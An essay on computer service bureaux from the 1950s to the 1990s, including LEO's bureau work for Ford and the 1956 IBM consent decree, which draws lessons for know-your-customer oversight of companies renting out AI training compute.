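# Computer service bureaux as a precedent for governing rented AI training compute

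## What computer bureaux were and what the comparison has to show

A computer service bureau was a business that processed other organisations' data on its own machines, or let them use those machines, for a fee. Bureaux flourished between the 1950s and the 1980s, when a computer cost more than most organisations could justify. Companies that rent out artificial intelligence (AI) chips now similarly own machines that most of their customers could not afford to buy, and through routine billing they learn who uses those machines and how heavily. Researchers and some governments would like to use that knowledge to monitor the development of the most powerful AI systems. Bureaux are a possible precedent because many organisations depended on computers the bureaux owned, though they are not obviously a good one.

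### Why firms bought processing

Thomas Haigh (2004), in *ADAPSO and the Service Bureau Industry, 1961–1968*, a history of the bureaux' American trade association, explains why a firm might buy processing instead of a computer. In the 1950s computers were very expensive, business managers had no experience of them, and delivery might take a couple of years. Conventional wisdom, known as Grosch's Law, held that large computers were much more efficient than small ones, so a medium-sized firm did better to share a large machine than to own a small one. A firm with its own computer also had to hire and keep programmers, and that cost did not fall when hardware prices did in the late 1960s.

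Many firms also had too little work to keep a computer busy. The British catering firm J. Lyons had a computer, LEO I, that also did payroll work for Ford at Dagenham. It calculated one employee's pay in 1.5 seconds. An experienced clerk needed eight minutes, according to Our Computer Heritage, a history of early British computers. At LEO I's speed, calculating pay for 1,100 employees takes less than half an hour. Reading the cards and printing the cheques took time too, but an employer of that size with little else to compute would have paid for a machine that was idle most of the week.

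Trade executives guessed that by 1968 the United States had at least 1,200 bureaux, with yearly sales approaching $800 million. Their figures appear in *An Approach to the Use of EDP in an Accounting Practice* (1968), an American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) guide for firms new to electronic data processing (EDP). At the Computer History Museum's *Service Bureau Pioneer History Meeting* (2010), founders recalled working for accountants, doctors' practices, non-profit associations and about 250 Pizza Hut stores. Many bureaux were tiny. Jim Houtz started one in Dubuque, Iowa, with $1,500 and ten IBM shares, and split the use of a single IBM computer equally with a credit union. Firms with their own computers also bought processing. Haigh reports that about 40 per cent of the work at Statistical Tabulating Corporation, the largest independent bureau of its kind, was overflow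 from customers whose own machines were full.

### Full service, hourly hire and time-sharing

Under full service, the bureau's staff wrote or supplied the program and ran the job, so the customer needed no technical staff. The customer handed over paper forms, punched cards or tapes, and got back printed reports, bills and cheques, along with updated tapes.

Under hourly hire, which Americans called block time, the customer rented the machine and brought its own programs. Either the owner or the customer supplied an operator. AICPA listed sellers other than bureaux: banks, insurance companies, other owners with hours to spare, and "time brokers" who arranged such deals.

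Time-sharing came later, and let many customers use one computer at once, each running a different program. Each customer had a teletypewriter on its own premises, connected to the machine by a communications line. Some wrote their own programs at the terminal and others used a standard set from the operator. In Britain, at least, time-sharing was slow to displace batch work, in which customers handed in whole jobs for the bureau to run. *The Market for ICL Based Bureaux in the UK* (1978), a survey by the consultancy INPUT of 68 bureaux with machines from the British manufacturer ICL, found that batch work still brought in more than three quarters of computer-time revenue. Batch work's share across all British bureaux was probably somewhat lower, because ICL's communications software was weak and bureaux with other makes of computer held a larger share of the remote market.

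In practice, full service and hourly hire differed in who paid for the programming. AICPA costed both for a real payroll, at a hospital near New York that issued 1,100 cheques every two weeks. A full-service bureau would charge about $10,560 a year, plus $7,000 once to set up the system. With hourly hire, 26 fifteen-minute runs a year at $60 an hour came to $390, and transport and stationery brought the total to $820. But the accountant offering the service first had to spend nearly $30,000 on analysts and programmers, and would need about three such customers to come close to breaking even in a year. Preparing the input cost the same $9,652 either way. Renting a computer outright started at about $1,000 a month, excluding programming.

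### Training runs and the companies that rent out chips

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. A training run is the whole computation that produces a model. It takes place on AI chips, processors that do very many simple multiplications and additions in parallel. A node is one computer, which may contain several chips. A cluster is a group of nodes linked so that they can work on a single job, and a data centre is the building that supplies clusters with power and cooling.

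A compute provider rents out AI chips to customers who use them remotely. Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud are large examples. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) puts the hardware behind an advanced model at tens of thousands of chips. It says that developers often rent because building such a facility costs so much up front and because large facilities run more cheaply. Both reasons also applied to a bureau's customers in 1960. Some leading AI firms, however, own their data centres or have an exclusive arrangement with one provider.

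The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP is a quantity. The speed of a chip is FLOP per second, and the two differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula by which a provider can work out a customer's total:

total FLOP = peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

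Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip can do 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second but averages 40 per cent of that. The total is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Legal thresholds meant to cover frontier training, the largest runs of their time, are set at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, so this run would exceed only the lower one. The provider knows which chips it rented out, how many and for how long, because it bills for them. Utilisation is less certain, and a provider that assumed 30 per cent instead of 40 would underestimate the total by a quarter.

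### Who holds which record

Three kinds of record matter for oversight. An identity record shows who the customer is, who owns it and how it pays. A usage record shows how much machine time or compute the customer used, and when. A content record consists of the customer's own programs, data and results.

Under full service, the bureau's truck collected the hospital's time cards and a list of changes, such as new employees and corrections. Bureau staff punched these onto cards, sorted the cards by employee number and merged them into a master deck. The bureau also kept each employee's year-to-date figures for one calendar year for tax purposes. It therefore held the content record and had to read it to do the job. Its usage record came from the bill, which charged 28 cents per cheque rather than by the hour. Under hourly hire, by contrast, the machine's owner logged the hours, while the customer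 owned the program and the cards and could take them away when the run ended.

| | Payroll, full service | Payroll, hourly hire | Training run on rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity record | Bureau, as far as billing required | Owner of the machine, as far as billing required | Provider; ownership details only if it asks for them |
| Usage record | Bureau, in cheques printed | Owner of the machine, in hours | Provider, in chips and hours, convertible to FLOP |
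| Content record | Bureau, which worked on it | Customer | On the provider's machines, under the customer's control |

Compute providers have good usage records for training runs because they need the data to bill customers and manage their machines. Heim and colleagues call them "inherently record keepers" for this reason. Providers have less complete records of customers' identities, since a payment method and an account name are enough to send an invoice. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that US providers check their largest customers by also collecting proof of incorporation and identifying the directors and the people who ultimately own or control the company.

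The provider may hold the training data, the code and the finished weights on its disks, but it has no need to read them and mostly does not. It can probably tell from the pattern of use that a large job is training. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, though, it cannot confirm what kind of data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Some providers have designed "confidential computing" services, which aim to make it technically impossible for the provider to see that code and data.

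A compute provider resembles a seller of machine hours, or the operator of a time-sharing system, much more than a full-service bureau that processed a hospital's payroll. The full-service bureau knew its customers' business, but this doesn't show that cloud providers can know theirs, because they provide a different kind of service.

### The model from banking

Writers on AI oversight have generally taken their model from banking. The term know-your-customer (KYC) comes from banking, where banks must establish who their customers are, find out who really owns a corporate customer, and watch for and report unusual activity. Egan and Heim adapted their list of customer checks from these duties. Heim and colleagues follow the same model and also cite airlines and telecommunications companies, but not computer bureaux, as private firms that keep records or check identities for the state. Later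 work has kept to the banking model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) introduces customer checks as a tool against money laundering and terrorist financing that could now apply to cloud providers, and both *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) and *Beyond Training* (2026) describe the idea by analogy with finance.

The bureau comparison still has to be worked out, and it needs to add something to the banking model, which already has decades of law behind it. The best reason to use it is that bureaux sold nearly the same thing as today's compute providers. A bank's record of a transfer gives the sum, the sender and the recipient, which are what an investigator wants to know, but a provider's record that a customer used 10,000 chips for 100 days leaves the purpose of the work to be inferred. An insurance company that rented its computer to a stranger for the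 evening had the same difficulty. Bureau customers could also leave and buy a machine. The AICPA advised accountants to treat full service, hourly hire and ownership as successive steps and to stop at whichever suited them. AI developers likewise build their own data centres, whereas few bank customers found a bank. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* names computing on a firm's own premises as one of the main gaps in what providers' records can show.

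### What a useful precedent has to share

A precedent for governing rented AI training compute should have an intermediary between the machine and its users, many customers for each intermediary, records that a government has some reason to want, and customers with a motive to hide.

Bureaux were clearly intermediaries with customers. This arrangement makes oversight through a provider attractive, because an authority can deal with one provider and reach all the firms it serves. But a government that wanted to reach every seller of computer time in 1968 would have had to deal with well over a thousand bureaux, plus every bank and insurer that sold spare evening time on its computers. Heim and colleagues observe that today there are far fewer compute providers with enough chips for frontier training than there are banks.

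The records match only partly. A tax authority had an obvious interest in the content of the hospital's master deck and year-to-date totals, which included wages and tax deductions. A tax inspector had no use for knowing that the payroll took a quarter of an hour on the machine. In overseeing AI training, the valuable facts are the total number of operations and the customer's name, and most proposals try to avoid examining the content.

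Customers mostly had no motive to hide the scale of their work from a bureau. A hospital gained nothing by looking small. Splitting its payroll among three bureaux would have risked paying to set up the system three times, and AICPA's guide notes that keypunch operators handled one large job more efficiently than several small ones. An employer that wanted to deceive the tax office could falsify the time cards, which would not change the machine hours. Customers did have secrets, but they wanted the bureau to help keep them. The guide advised customers to investigate a bureau's finances, experience and ability to keep data secure, and to settle costs, liability and the return of data in the contract. It did not mention any check by the bureau on the customer, though this proves little by itself because the guide was written for buyers.

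After US law required banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some people began splitting their transactions across days and accounts to stay under the limit, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim expect AI developers who want to avoid notice to try the same with training runs. If the reporting threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a developer with a run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP has a reason to pose as four smaller customers. Banks provide much better evidence than bureaux of how people respond to that kind of incentive.

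## LEO: a catering firm's computer that ran other firms' payrolls

J. Lyons and Co. built a computer to handle its own paperwork and was soon running other organisations' work on it. Lyons owned bakeries, hotels and about 180 teashops, where it made a profit of one farthing (a quarter of an old penny) on a typical meal. *The Legacy of LEO* (Mason, 2004) describes how two Lyons managers toured American computer projects in 1947 and found nobody working on a machine that would suit the company's offices. Lyons then gave Cambridge University money and lent it a technician to help finish the university's computer, EDSAC, in return for advice on building its own. Lyons spent 1948 looking for a contractor, found none, and set up an electronics workshop at Cadby Hall, its premises in west London. The workshop built LEO I, short for Lyons Electronic Office. In September 1951 LEO I correctly valued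 a week's output of bread and cakes, and by early December it was doing this every week.

The first outside customer approached Lyons before then. T. R. Thompson, one of the two managers, wrote a dated timeline of the project, which the Centre for Computing History's *55876 LEO Chronicle (with 1955-61 extension)* summarises. On 16 November 1951 Brigadier Hinds of the Ordnance Board, part of the Ministry of Supply, offered Lyons some ballistic calculations. The ministry, which equipped the armed forces, offered £300 for the work, according to Our Computer Heritage's *Programming and software for the LEO I computer* (2011). A contract for daily computations followed in January 1952. Mason dates the job to April 1952 and calls it the first recorded bureau job on any British computer. But according to Thompson's timeline, LEO I was calculating for the Meteorological Office by January, so that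 work may have come first.

Other customers soon followed. In July 1952 Lyons agreed to produce annuity tables for the Institute of Actuaries, and in March 1953 the Inland Revenue asked about tables for deducting income tax from wages. Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024) also mentions technical calculations for the aircraft industry and the shortest distance between every pair of British Rail stations, which the railway needed to set fares lawfully. Frank Land, an early member of the LEO team, recalls in *The story of LEO* that Kodak was also a customer.

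Much of the early outside work was scientific, probably because scientific jobs involved a lot of arithmetic and little data. A payroll requires reading and printing data for every employee, which LEO I could not do reliably at first. Lyons had ordered the computer's input and output equipment from Standard Telephones and Cables, but gave up on it in August 1953 because it was troublesome. Lyons used punched-card equipment from another supplier instead, and by early 1954 it was paying some of its own staff by computer every week. In November 1954 it founded a subsidiary, LEO Computers Ltd, to build and sell a successor, LEO II.

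### Ford's payroll

A payroll program needed a good deal of personal information to pay each person correctly. Lyons's own program dealt with tax, National Insurance, holiday pay, sick pay, loan repayments and subscriptions to clubs and societies. Many employees took their wages in cash, so the program also worked out how many of each note and coin to send to each collection point.

Mason reports that before LEO's analysts wrote any code, they studied the wages office's procedures, wrote them down in ordinary language, and reviewed the results with the office's managers. They then drew the whole job as a hierarchy of flow charts, which they intended any intelligent lay person involved to be able to follow.

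Lyons tried the program on its own employees first. It ran a pilot for a few bakeries in July 1953 and within a year was using the program to pay 10,000 of its roughly 30,000 employees. It stopped there because it had no second computer to fall back on if LEO I failed.

Ford's payroll came next. The LEO archive dates the first run to 14 November 1955, for 700 employees, though some accounts say 1956. The number grew to 6,000 in 1956 and 10,300 by May 1957, when Lyons took delivery of the first LEO II. So for a year or more, thousands of Ford workers depended on a single computer owned by a caterer for their wages. According to Mason, no LEO computer ever failed to produce a payroll on time.

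LEO Computers also knew roughly how much machine time a payroll used. The Centre for Computing History's *L1* describes a January 1955 note in which the programmer Derek Hemy calculated that LEO I took 2.515 seconds to work out one employee's weekly wages, longer than the usual figure of 1.5 seconds. Hemy proposed a standard charge of sixpence per employee, including the punched cards and the payslip.

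If Ford's payroll ran at Hemy's speed, it took about half an hour for 700 employees and a little over seven hours for 10,300. From the machine log alone, Lyons could have seen Ford's use grow nearly fifteenfold in eighteen months. But Lyons hardly needed the log to know the size of Ford's payroll, because it printed the payslips.

Margaret Fox, a LEO programmer, recalled that her first job was working on the Ford payroll under a more senior programmer, Mary Blood. "That was all done from Cadby Hall," she said in the LEO Computers Society interview *Margaret Fox (Margaret James)* (2017). Ford supplied the facts about its workers, and LEO's staff turned them into a program and ran it.

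Ford later bought two LEO II computers. The first went to its spare-parts depot at Aveley in December 1958, where it handled stock control, invoicing and management reports, according to Our Computer Heritage's *LEO II delivery list* (2005). Land (2006), in *Leo II and the model T Ford*, attributes the Aveley system's success to combining the computer effectively with older punched-card equipment. Ford did not get a LEO II for payroll until January 1961, at Dagenham, so the bureau presumably kept running the payroll until then.

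### Other customers that got their own machines

Stewarts and Lloyds, a steelmaker in Corby, left much faster. Its payroll pilot began on the first LEO II in May 1957, and it had its own LEO II by June 1958. The Computer History Museum's *LEO II main console display tube* gives the price of this machine as £90,000. At sixpence per employee per week, a payroll of 10,300 people would have cost about £13,400 a year. At that rate, a firm as large as Ford would have needed almost seven years to recover the purchase price from payroll alone. Sixpence was Lyons's internal charge, and outside customers may well have paid more, which would have shortened this period. Even so, a buyer had good reason to use its machine for other work as well.

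In January 1959 David Caminer, who was in charge of LEO's programming, gave Stewarts and Lloyds a paper suggesting other work for the computer. The Centre for Computing History's *56690 Choosing an Application* summarises his suggestions. The payroll could be extended to cover the rent that employees owed to three local authorities, their savings accounts and loans, and statistics on overtime. The computer could also calculate the stresses in pipes for power stations. For a fairly simple layout, this took a technician a week but took LEO minutes. The company received such orders irregularly but wanted the answers quickly, which is easier to arrange on its own computer than on a bureau's schedule.

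The Met Office also moved to its own computer, as did CAV, which made diesel injection equipment. CAV began with design calculations on LEO I and later had its weekly payroll run on one of the bureau's LEO IIs. While choosing between LEO and IBM, it sent an employee on the same LEO training course as Fox, who remembered him asking many questions about how IBM did things. CAV chose LEO and installed its computer in Acton behind a large picture window so that the public could watch. Renold Chains also moved from the bureau to its own computer, buying a LEO III in 1965, according to the Centre for Computing History's *66651 L1 Payroll Job Specification Draft*.

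Nine of the eleven LEO IIs went to outside organisations. Lyons and LEO Computers kept the other two for Lyons's own work and for bureau clients. Several buyers were former bureau customers, so LEO Computers kept their business and still knew something about what they were doing. Fox, for example, worked on programs at the offices of the film manufacturer Ilford and later at CAV in Acton. Both companies had their own LEO computers. LEO's staff would have found it much harder to keep track of a customer that bought from a different manufacturer or hired its own programmers.

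### Secret work

The customers worried about the military jobs more than Lyons did. Staff who worked on them signed the Official Secrets Act, the British law against disclosing state secrets, and Lyons closed off the computer room while the jobs ran. The ballistics calculations took place after hours, according to the Computer History Museum's *LEO, The Automatic Office*. In September 1952 Lyons also agreed to do guided-missile calculations for the aircraft-industry firm De Havilland Propellers.

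One programmer, apparently Leo Fantl, could not work on a job because he lacked security clearance. The Centre for Computing History's *Leo Fantl* records that he came to Britain in 1939 as a refugee from Czechoslovakia and then served in the Royal Air Force. The story is hard to reconcile with his career. The History of Computing Project describes him as the programming contact for LEO's scientific customers and says he worked on everything from weather forecasting to ballistic and missile calculations. Perhaps the refusal applied to a particular job, or lasted only for a time.

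In these cases the government checked the bureau, whereas in bank-style customer checks the supplier investigates the customer. Lyons had little reason to investigate the Ordnance Board, which was part of the state, but the board had good reason to worry about who at Lyons would see its figures. LEO's secret work is therefore good evidence that a bureau could keep a customer's secrets, but not that it would have noticed a customer hiding a dangerous project, because these customers told Lyons what they wanted.

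The jobs do show how little a customer's name can reveal. An official reading an identity record for De Havilland Propellers would probably have guessed that the calculations concerned propellers. Glyn Mills was a bank, but the payroll it sent to LEO was for Army and Royal Air Force officers. LEO's staff knew what these jobs were because they had to program them.

### What LEO's staff knew and a provider of bare machines does not

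Writing a customer's program took a long time and gave several people at the bureau a detailed understanding of the job. Fox remembered spending "such a long time" coding the Glyn Mills payroll, after which somebody else had to check all of it before it went on the computer. A tax inspector who wanted to know how an employer calculated deductions could have learned a great deal from Fox, from her colleague, or from flow charts like those for the Lyons payroll, but would still have had to find out elsewhere whether the employer's figures were true.

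A compute provider that rents out bare machines has no equivalent of Fox, and is in roughly the position Lyons would have been in with only the machine log. From the log, Lyons could have guessed that a seven-hour job run every week just before payday was a payroll. A job that ran every day would have been harder to identify, since it might have been calculating artillery tables or weather forecasts. Similarly, a cloud provider that recognises a training run from its pattern of use cannot tell from that pattern what the customer intends to do with the model.

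Some providers may learn more than this. If a provider's engineers help a customer get its code working across thousands of chips, they will see at least part of the code, much as LEO's programmers saw the work at CAV when the computer was no longer theirs. A provider's knowledge depends mostly on how much of the work its staff do, and owning the machine gives it only the log in addition. One provider could therefore know a lot about one customer's training run and almost nothing about the next customer's, even if both rented identical chips in the same building.

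Even a provider with full access would be less able to predict the result of a customer's work than LEO's staff were. Anyone who reads a payroll program carefully can tell what it will print for a given employee. Training code shows how a model will learn, and perhaps what from, but an overseer generally has to test the finished model to find out what it can do. Access to content would mainly help the overseer check narrower facts, such as which data the developer used.

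Anyone at the bureau who could have explained one of the Ordnance Board's jobs to an inspector could also have leaked it, which is why the government wanted signatures, clearances and a closed room. A rule that made cloud staff read their customers' training code would create the same risk for AI developers, and the risk would be worse for some of them. Lyons was a caterer and did not develop missiles, but Google and Microsoft build AI models as well as renting out chips, so some developers would be showing their code to a competitor.

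## IBM's bureaux, hourly machine hire and the independents

IBM sold bureau work for about two decades before it had a computer. It used tabulators, machines that read punched cards and counted or added up the data on them. IBM's *Time-sharing*, a piece of company history, traces the idea to 1922, when the company's president, Thomas J. Watson Sr., noticed that many firms were too small to afford a tabulator and that others had one but were reluctant to get a second just for busy periods. A bureau could serve both kinds of firm for a modest fee. IBM set up a Service Bureau Division in 1932 and had a bureau in Stockholm by 1934.

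The division never earned as much as 4 per cent of IBM's revenue. It was more useful for finding customers, many of which grew and then acquired their own IBM machines, much as several of LEO's bureau customers later bought LEO computers. History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* adds that manufacturers used their bureaux to demonstrate machines, install customers' software in advance and take on overflow work.

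IBM also supplied machines to independent bureaux, which competed with its own. IBM could afford to lose money processing a small firm's payroll if the firm later rented an IBM machine, but an independent that kept losing money on such work would go out of business.

### The decree of 1956

The US government sued IBM in January 1952 under the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Memorandum in Support of Judgment Termination*, the government alleged that IBM leased its tabulating machines but refused to sell them, and used the leases to limit what customers did with them. The case was settled without a trial on 25 January 1956, when the court entered a consent decree, an order whose terms both sides accept. IBM admitted no wrongdoing.

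The U.S. District Court's decree in *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956) defines "service bureau business" as using tabulating or electronic data processing machines to prepare "accounting, statistical and mathematical information and reports for others on a fee basis". It gave IBM a year to move all its contracts for such work into a separate company, which became the Service Bureau Corporation. IBM could own all of this company but could not put the IBM name on it. The two could not share employees, and the new company could not hire anyone to take orders for IBM machines. For the first five years, the court had to approve a majority of the new company's directors.

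The Service Bureau Corporation had to keep separate and complete accounts, which independent accountants audited every year. Its prices had to reflect all the expenses of the work, although it could cut a price to match a competitor's. IBM could supply it with machines only on the same terms, conditions and delivery schedules as other bureaux. Delivery mattered because a bureau that got a new computer first could sign up customers while its rivals waited. IBM also had to offer rival bureaux, at a reasonable charge, the instruction books it gave its own bureaux.

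The government had originally wanted IBM to give up its bureaux altogether. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Support of Partial Termination* (1995) recounts this and explains that the compromise was meant to put independent bureaux on an equal footing with IBM's. It also describes IBM's bureau company as the only significant one of the time, which is probably too strong, since Statistical Tabulating Corporation had been in business since 1936. *ADAPSO and the Service Bureau Industry, 1961–1968* also cites a 1955 list of 36 American and British centres that sold computing, although universities dominated the list and much of the work was scientific.

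IBM's corporate timeline (IBM, 2001) dates the new company to 1957, while Haigh puts the split in 1956. The company grew to 72 offices, the most extensive bureau operation in the United States.

### What the accounts recorded

An auditor could use the accounts to check whether IBM was subsidising its bureau. If the hospital near New York whose payroll AICPA priced had taken that work to the Service Bureau Corporation, the accounts would have shown the fees alongside the keypunch operators' wages, the rent for the machine and a share of the overheads. The auditor could have compared the fees with the costs without learning what any nurse earned. The ledgers presumably named the hospital, because it owed money. But the decree did not require any record of the programs the hospital ran, the data it sent or the hours its job took.

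The government's one known inquiry into these prices dealt only with the same questions, and what customers typed at their terminals had no bearing on it. In 1968 the U.S. Department of Justice decided that two of IBM's time-sharing services belonged in the subsidiary. These were Call/360 Basic, which customers used to write their own programs in the BASIC language, and Call/360 Datatext, an early form of word processing. IBM transferred both, and the department began investigating whether IBM had priced them as the decree required. It postponed the investigation in 1971 because it was by then pursuing a much larger antitrust case against IBM.

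One competitor's recollection suggests that the Service Bureau Corporation did not undercut the independents. John Rollins started a bureau for non-profit associations in Washington in 1968. At the Computer History Museum's meeting of bureau founders, he recalled that IBM's bureau was "very expensive" and that his firm therefore felt safe. But he did not attribute its prices to the decree, and a company with 72 offices may have had high costs regardless of the decree.

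Another clause barred IBM from requiring anyone who leased or bought one of its standard machines to disclose what the machine was for. The decree gives no reason, but the complaint about restrictive leases suggests that the clause was meant to make it harder for IBM to forbid some uses or charge more for the valuable ones. The clause protected customers by limiting what a powerful supplier knew about them, whereas Egan and Heim's proposed customer checks would have providers gather more information about their largest customers.

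The clause would not have stopped a customer from volunteering the information to IBM, or a government from asking the customer directly. The decree also leaves unclear whether someone who rented a machine by the hour on IBM's premises counted as a lessee. The clause is not a legal obstacle to customer checks today, but it shows why a developer might object to them.

IBM could still measure how much its customers used their machines. The rent covered one shift a day and IBM charged for extra hours, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM Rental Practice*, a set of recollections about the IBM 1401, a popular computer of the 1960s. IBM's engineers fitted meters to count those hours, including on some 1401s that customers already had. Several people recalled, with some uncertainty, that IBM charged about 40 per cent of the normal rent for the extra hours. The meters let IBM record how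 much a computer on somebody else's premises was used without recording what it was used for. Customers that bought their machines paid no extra-shift rent, so IBM no longer needed their readings to charge for extra hours.

### Renting a 7070 by the hour

On 3 August 1959 IBM announced a service called the Datacenter. Customers would rent time by the hour on an IBM 7070, a transistorised computer introduced the year before, and bring their own programmers and operators. IBM planned the first three for New York, Chicago and Los Angeles and expected eventually to have 25 to 30. Chuck (2017), a contributor to a mailing list on classic computers, quotes the announcement from a chronology kept by IBM's Data Processing Division.

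To bill a customer for hourly hire, IBM needed only the customer's name and the number of hours used, whereas under full service its staff would have had to handle the customer's data. An IBM employee in the room might have noticed payslips coming off the printer, but the arrangement did not depend on anyone noticing. IBM probably knew roughly as much about an hourly customer as Lyons would have known about Ford from LEO's machine log alone.

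A Datacenter had one advantage over a modern compute provider. The customer's operators had to work in a building in the middle of a city, so IBM could at least see who they were. An AI developer can rent thousands of chips without anybody from the provider meeting its staff, so the provider has to establish who they are from documents.

IBM's Data Processing Division, not the Service Bureau Corporation, introduced the Datacenters. This may have been allowed because the decree defined bureau business as preparing information and reports for others, and at a Datacenter the customers did this work themselves. The department read the definition closely. In 1957 it considered a contract under which IBM supplied the Office of Naval Research with staff, facilities and programming. It concluded that IBM was preparing information for someone else but was not in the bureau business, because the Navy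 reimbursed IBM's costs but paid no fee.

Time-sharing was harder to classify. In 1966 Manley Irwin, who worked at the Federal Communications Commission, asked whether IBM was selling computer time over telephone lines or processing customers' data for a fee. History of Computer Communications quotes his conclusion that the answer was unclear, and that IBM seemed to be hedging by having both the parent company and the subsidiary set up time-sharing centres. In 1968 the department put Call/360 Basic in the subsidiary, which meant treating it as bureau business even though customers did their own programming. But when IBM launched the IBM Information Network in 1982, the department did not make IBM put it in a separate company, although customers could also write and test programs on its central computer.

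Today's compute providers would be even harder to fit under the 1956 wording. A company that rents out only chips prepares no reports for anyone, and a training run produces a set of weights, which is hard to describe as accounting or statistical information. It would be better to define these companies in a rule by the machines they make available than by what those machines produce.

### Why the decree's terms ended

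In 1973, well before it was free of the decree, IBM sold the Service Bureau Corporation to Control Data Corporation, a rival computer manufacturer. IBM's timeline lists the sale as part of the out-of-court settlement of an antitrust suit that Control Data had brought. IBM also agreed to stay out of the bureau business for six years. The sale brought about the separation the government had originally asked for, seventeen years after the decree.

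IBM began selling computer services again in 1982. In 1991 it gathered them into a new subsidiary, Integrated Systems Solutions Corporation, partly so that it could do jobs such as clearing cheques and processing insurance claims without breaching the decree. In June 1994 it asked the court to end the decree entirely.

By 1995 the U.S. Department of Justice was ready to drop the bureau terms. The new subsidiary was the second-largest provider of computer services, but the department had no evidence that it dominated any one service. Customers knew more about computers than they had in 1956, so a bureau was less useful for steering them towards IBM machines, and competing manufacturers could set up service companies or partner with existing ones. The definition was also out of date, since it did not cover standby computing for customers whose systems had failed, or most consulting and management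 work.

Keeping the companies apart also had a cost. IBM claimed that the decree had forced it to charge its subsidiary over $200 million more for hardware and software in 1994 than it otherwise would have. The department could not substantiate the figure, but it accepted that closer coordination would probably save money and thought that some of the savings might reach customers through lower prices.

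The court ended the bureau terms on 17 January 1996. The ban on requiring customers to disclose a machine's use ended at the same time for most of IBM's computers, but not for the AS/400 and the larger System/390, the two families in which the department thought IBM might still have market power. In July 1996 the parties agreed that the ban should expire in 2000 for the AS/400 and in 2001 for the System/390, which gave customers and competitors time to adjust.

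The accounts were meant to protect competitors, who no longer needed them. Nobody in these proceedings argued that the accounts had helped the government monitor computing, or that ending them would make monitoring harder.

### Bureaux that bought from other bureaux

Some bureaux had no computer. Three friends founded Computech in New York in 1958 with $5,000, which was enough to rent a small office. They rented time on computers and punched-card machines from other bureaux, particularly the Service Bureau Corporation. Haigh's biography of one founder, Bernard Goldstein, lists the US Navy and the chemical company Union Carbide among the customers. Computech also calculated royalties for music publishers and processed market research data. Both services began as single consulting projects and became regular business.

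Computech knew its customers because Goldstein had knocked on their doors and the firm had to understand their problems to solve them. The Service Bureau Corporation only had to know Computech. It might have guessed who Computech's customers were from some of the work, such as royalty statements bearing a publisher's or composer's name, but pages of engineering results may have had no name on them.

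The usage records would have been misleading too. If Computech ran ten hours of work for each of three customers at one bureau, the bureau's log showed a single customer with thirty hours. If it split thirty hours of the Navy's work evenly between three bureaux, each log showed only ten. Computech had ordinary business reasons for doing either, since it would have used whichever machines were available or cheap. Only its own books could have matched the total hours to the final customer, so an official who wanted both would have had to visit Computech's rented office, which had no computer. The same problem arises today when a developer rents chips through a reseller instead of directly from their owner.

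At Accountants Computer Service, the machine's owner knew much more about the final customers. Five Nashville accounting firms founded the service in 1967 because they could not keep up with their clients' ledgers and tax returns by hand. They hired professionals to run it and were at first its only customers. Accounting firms elsewhere in Tennessee joined over the next two years.

A shopkeeper whose books went through this bureau dealt with an accountant and may never have heard of Accountants Computer Service. The bureau had no contract with the shopkeeper, but its staff keyed in the figures. Stu Miller, who joined in 1973, told the Computer History Museum meeting that people walked round tables assembling printed tax returns from small stacks of pages, and sometimes got them wrong. Each return had to identify the taxpayer and state the income, so the bureau's content records identified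 the final customer even if its invoices named only the accountants.

The tax program came from yet another company. Jim Mann had designed it at a bureau in Wichita, Kansas, that was three-quarters owned by an accounting firm, and licensed it to four similar organisations. Mann could have explained exactly how the program calculated the tax, because he had worked largely from the instructions on the back of the government's forms. But licensing it to Nashville gave him no reason to know whose tax it calculated there.

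Accountants Computer Service knew the final customer because it could not do the job without names, while the Service Bureau Corporation may not have known who Computech's customer was. The number of intermediaries does not explain this difference, since both chains had a firm in the middle. A training run can be done without names, so a cloud provider whose customer is a reseller is in the same position as the Service Bureau Corporation was with Computech, and is less likely to learn who the final customer is by chance from the output.

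### When the provider is also a competitor

Computech bought time from a company that competed with it for customers. Google and the AI developer Anthropic have a similar relationship. Anthropic rents chips that Google designs to develop its Claude models, which compete with Google's Gemini models. Google has also invested in Anthropic.

The 1956 terms, applied to Google, would put Gemini's developers in a separate company with audited accounts. That company would pay for chips on the same terms as Anthropic and wait as long for them. Equal delivery times could matter more than equal prices, because a developer that gets its chips six months late may have to release its model six months late.

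As a side effect, these terms would help oversight. Customer checks don't cover a company that trains a model on its own chips, because it isn't buying computing from anyone. If Gemini's developers had to buy their computing from a separate Google company, someone could estimate from the invoices how much they used.

Annual accounts would still be much too coarse to identify a training run. The run described earlier, on 10,000 chips for 100 days, takes 24 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs $48 million, which could go unnoticed in a large developer's total spending on computers. An overseer would need the underlying bills, showing the number of chips and the dates. The 1956 decree did not require anything that detailed.

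Competition rules are also easier to enforce than safety rules, because when a provider subsidises its own business, its rivals lose money and complain. The independents' trade association fought a long campaign in the 1960s against banks that used spare computer time to process customers' payrolls at little or no extra charge. *ADAPSO and the Service Bureau Industry* describes a case that reached the Supreme Court over whether the association had the right to sue. The association dropped its main case in 1971, and its executive committee called the result "a crushing defeat", but the campaign had kept the banks under scrutiny. No rival loses business when a cloud provider forgets to record the size of a training run, so a government would have to look for such failures itself.

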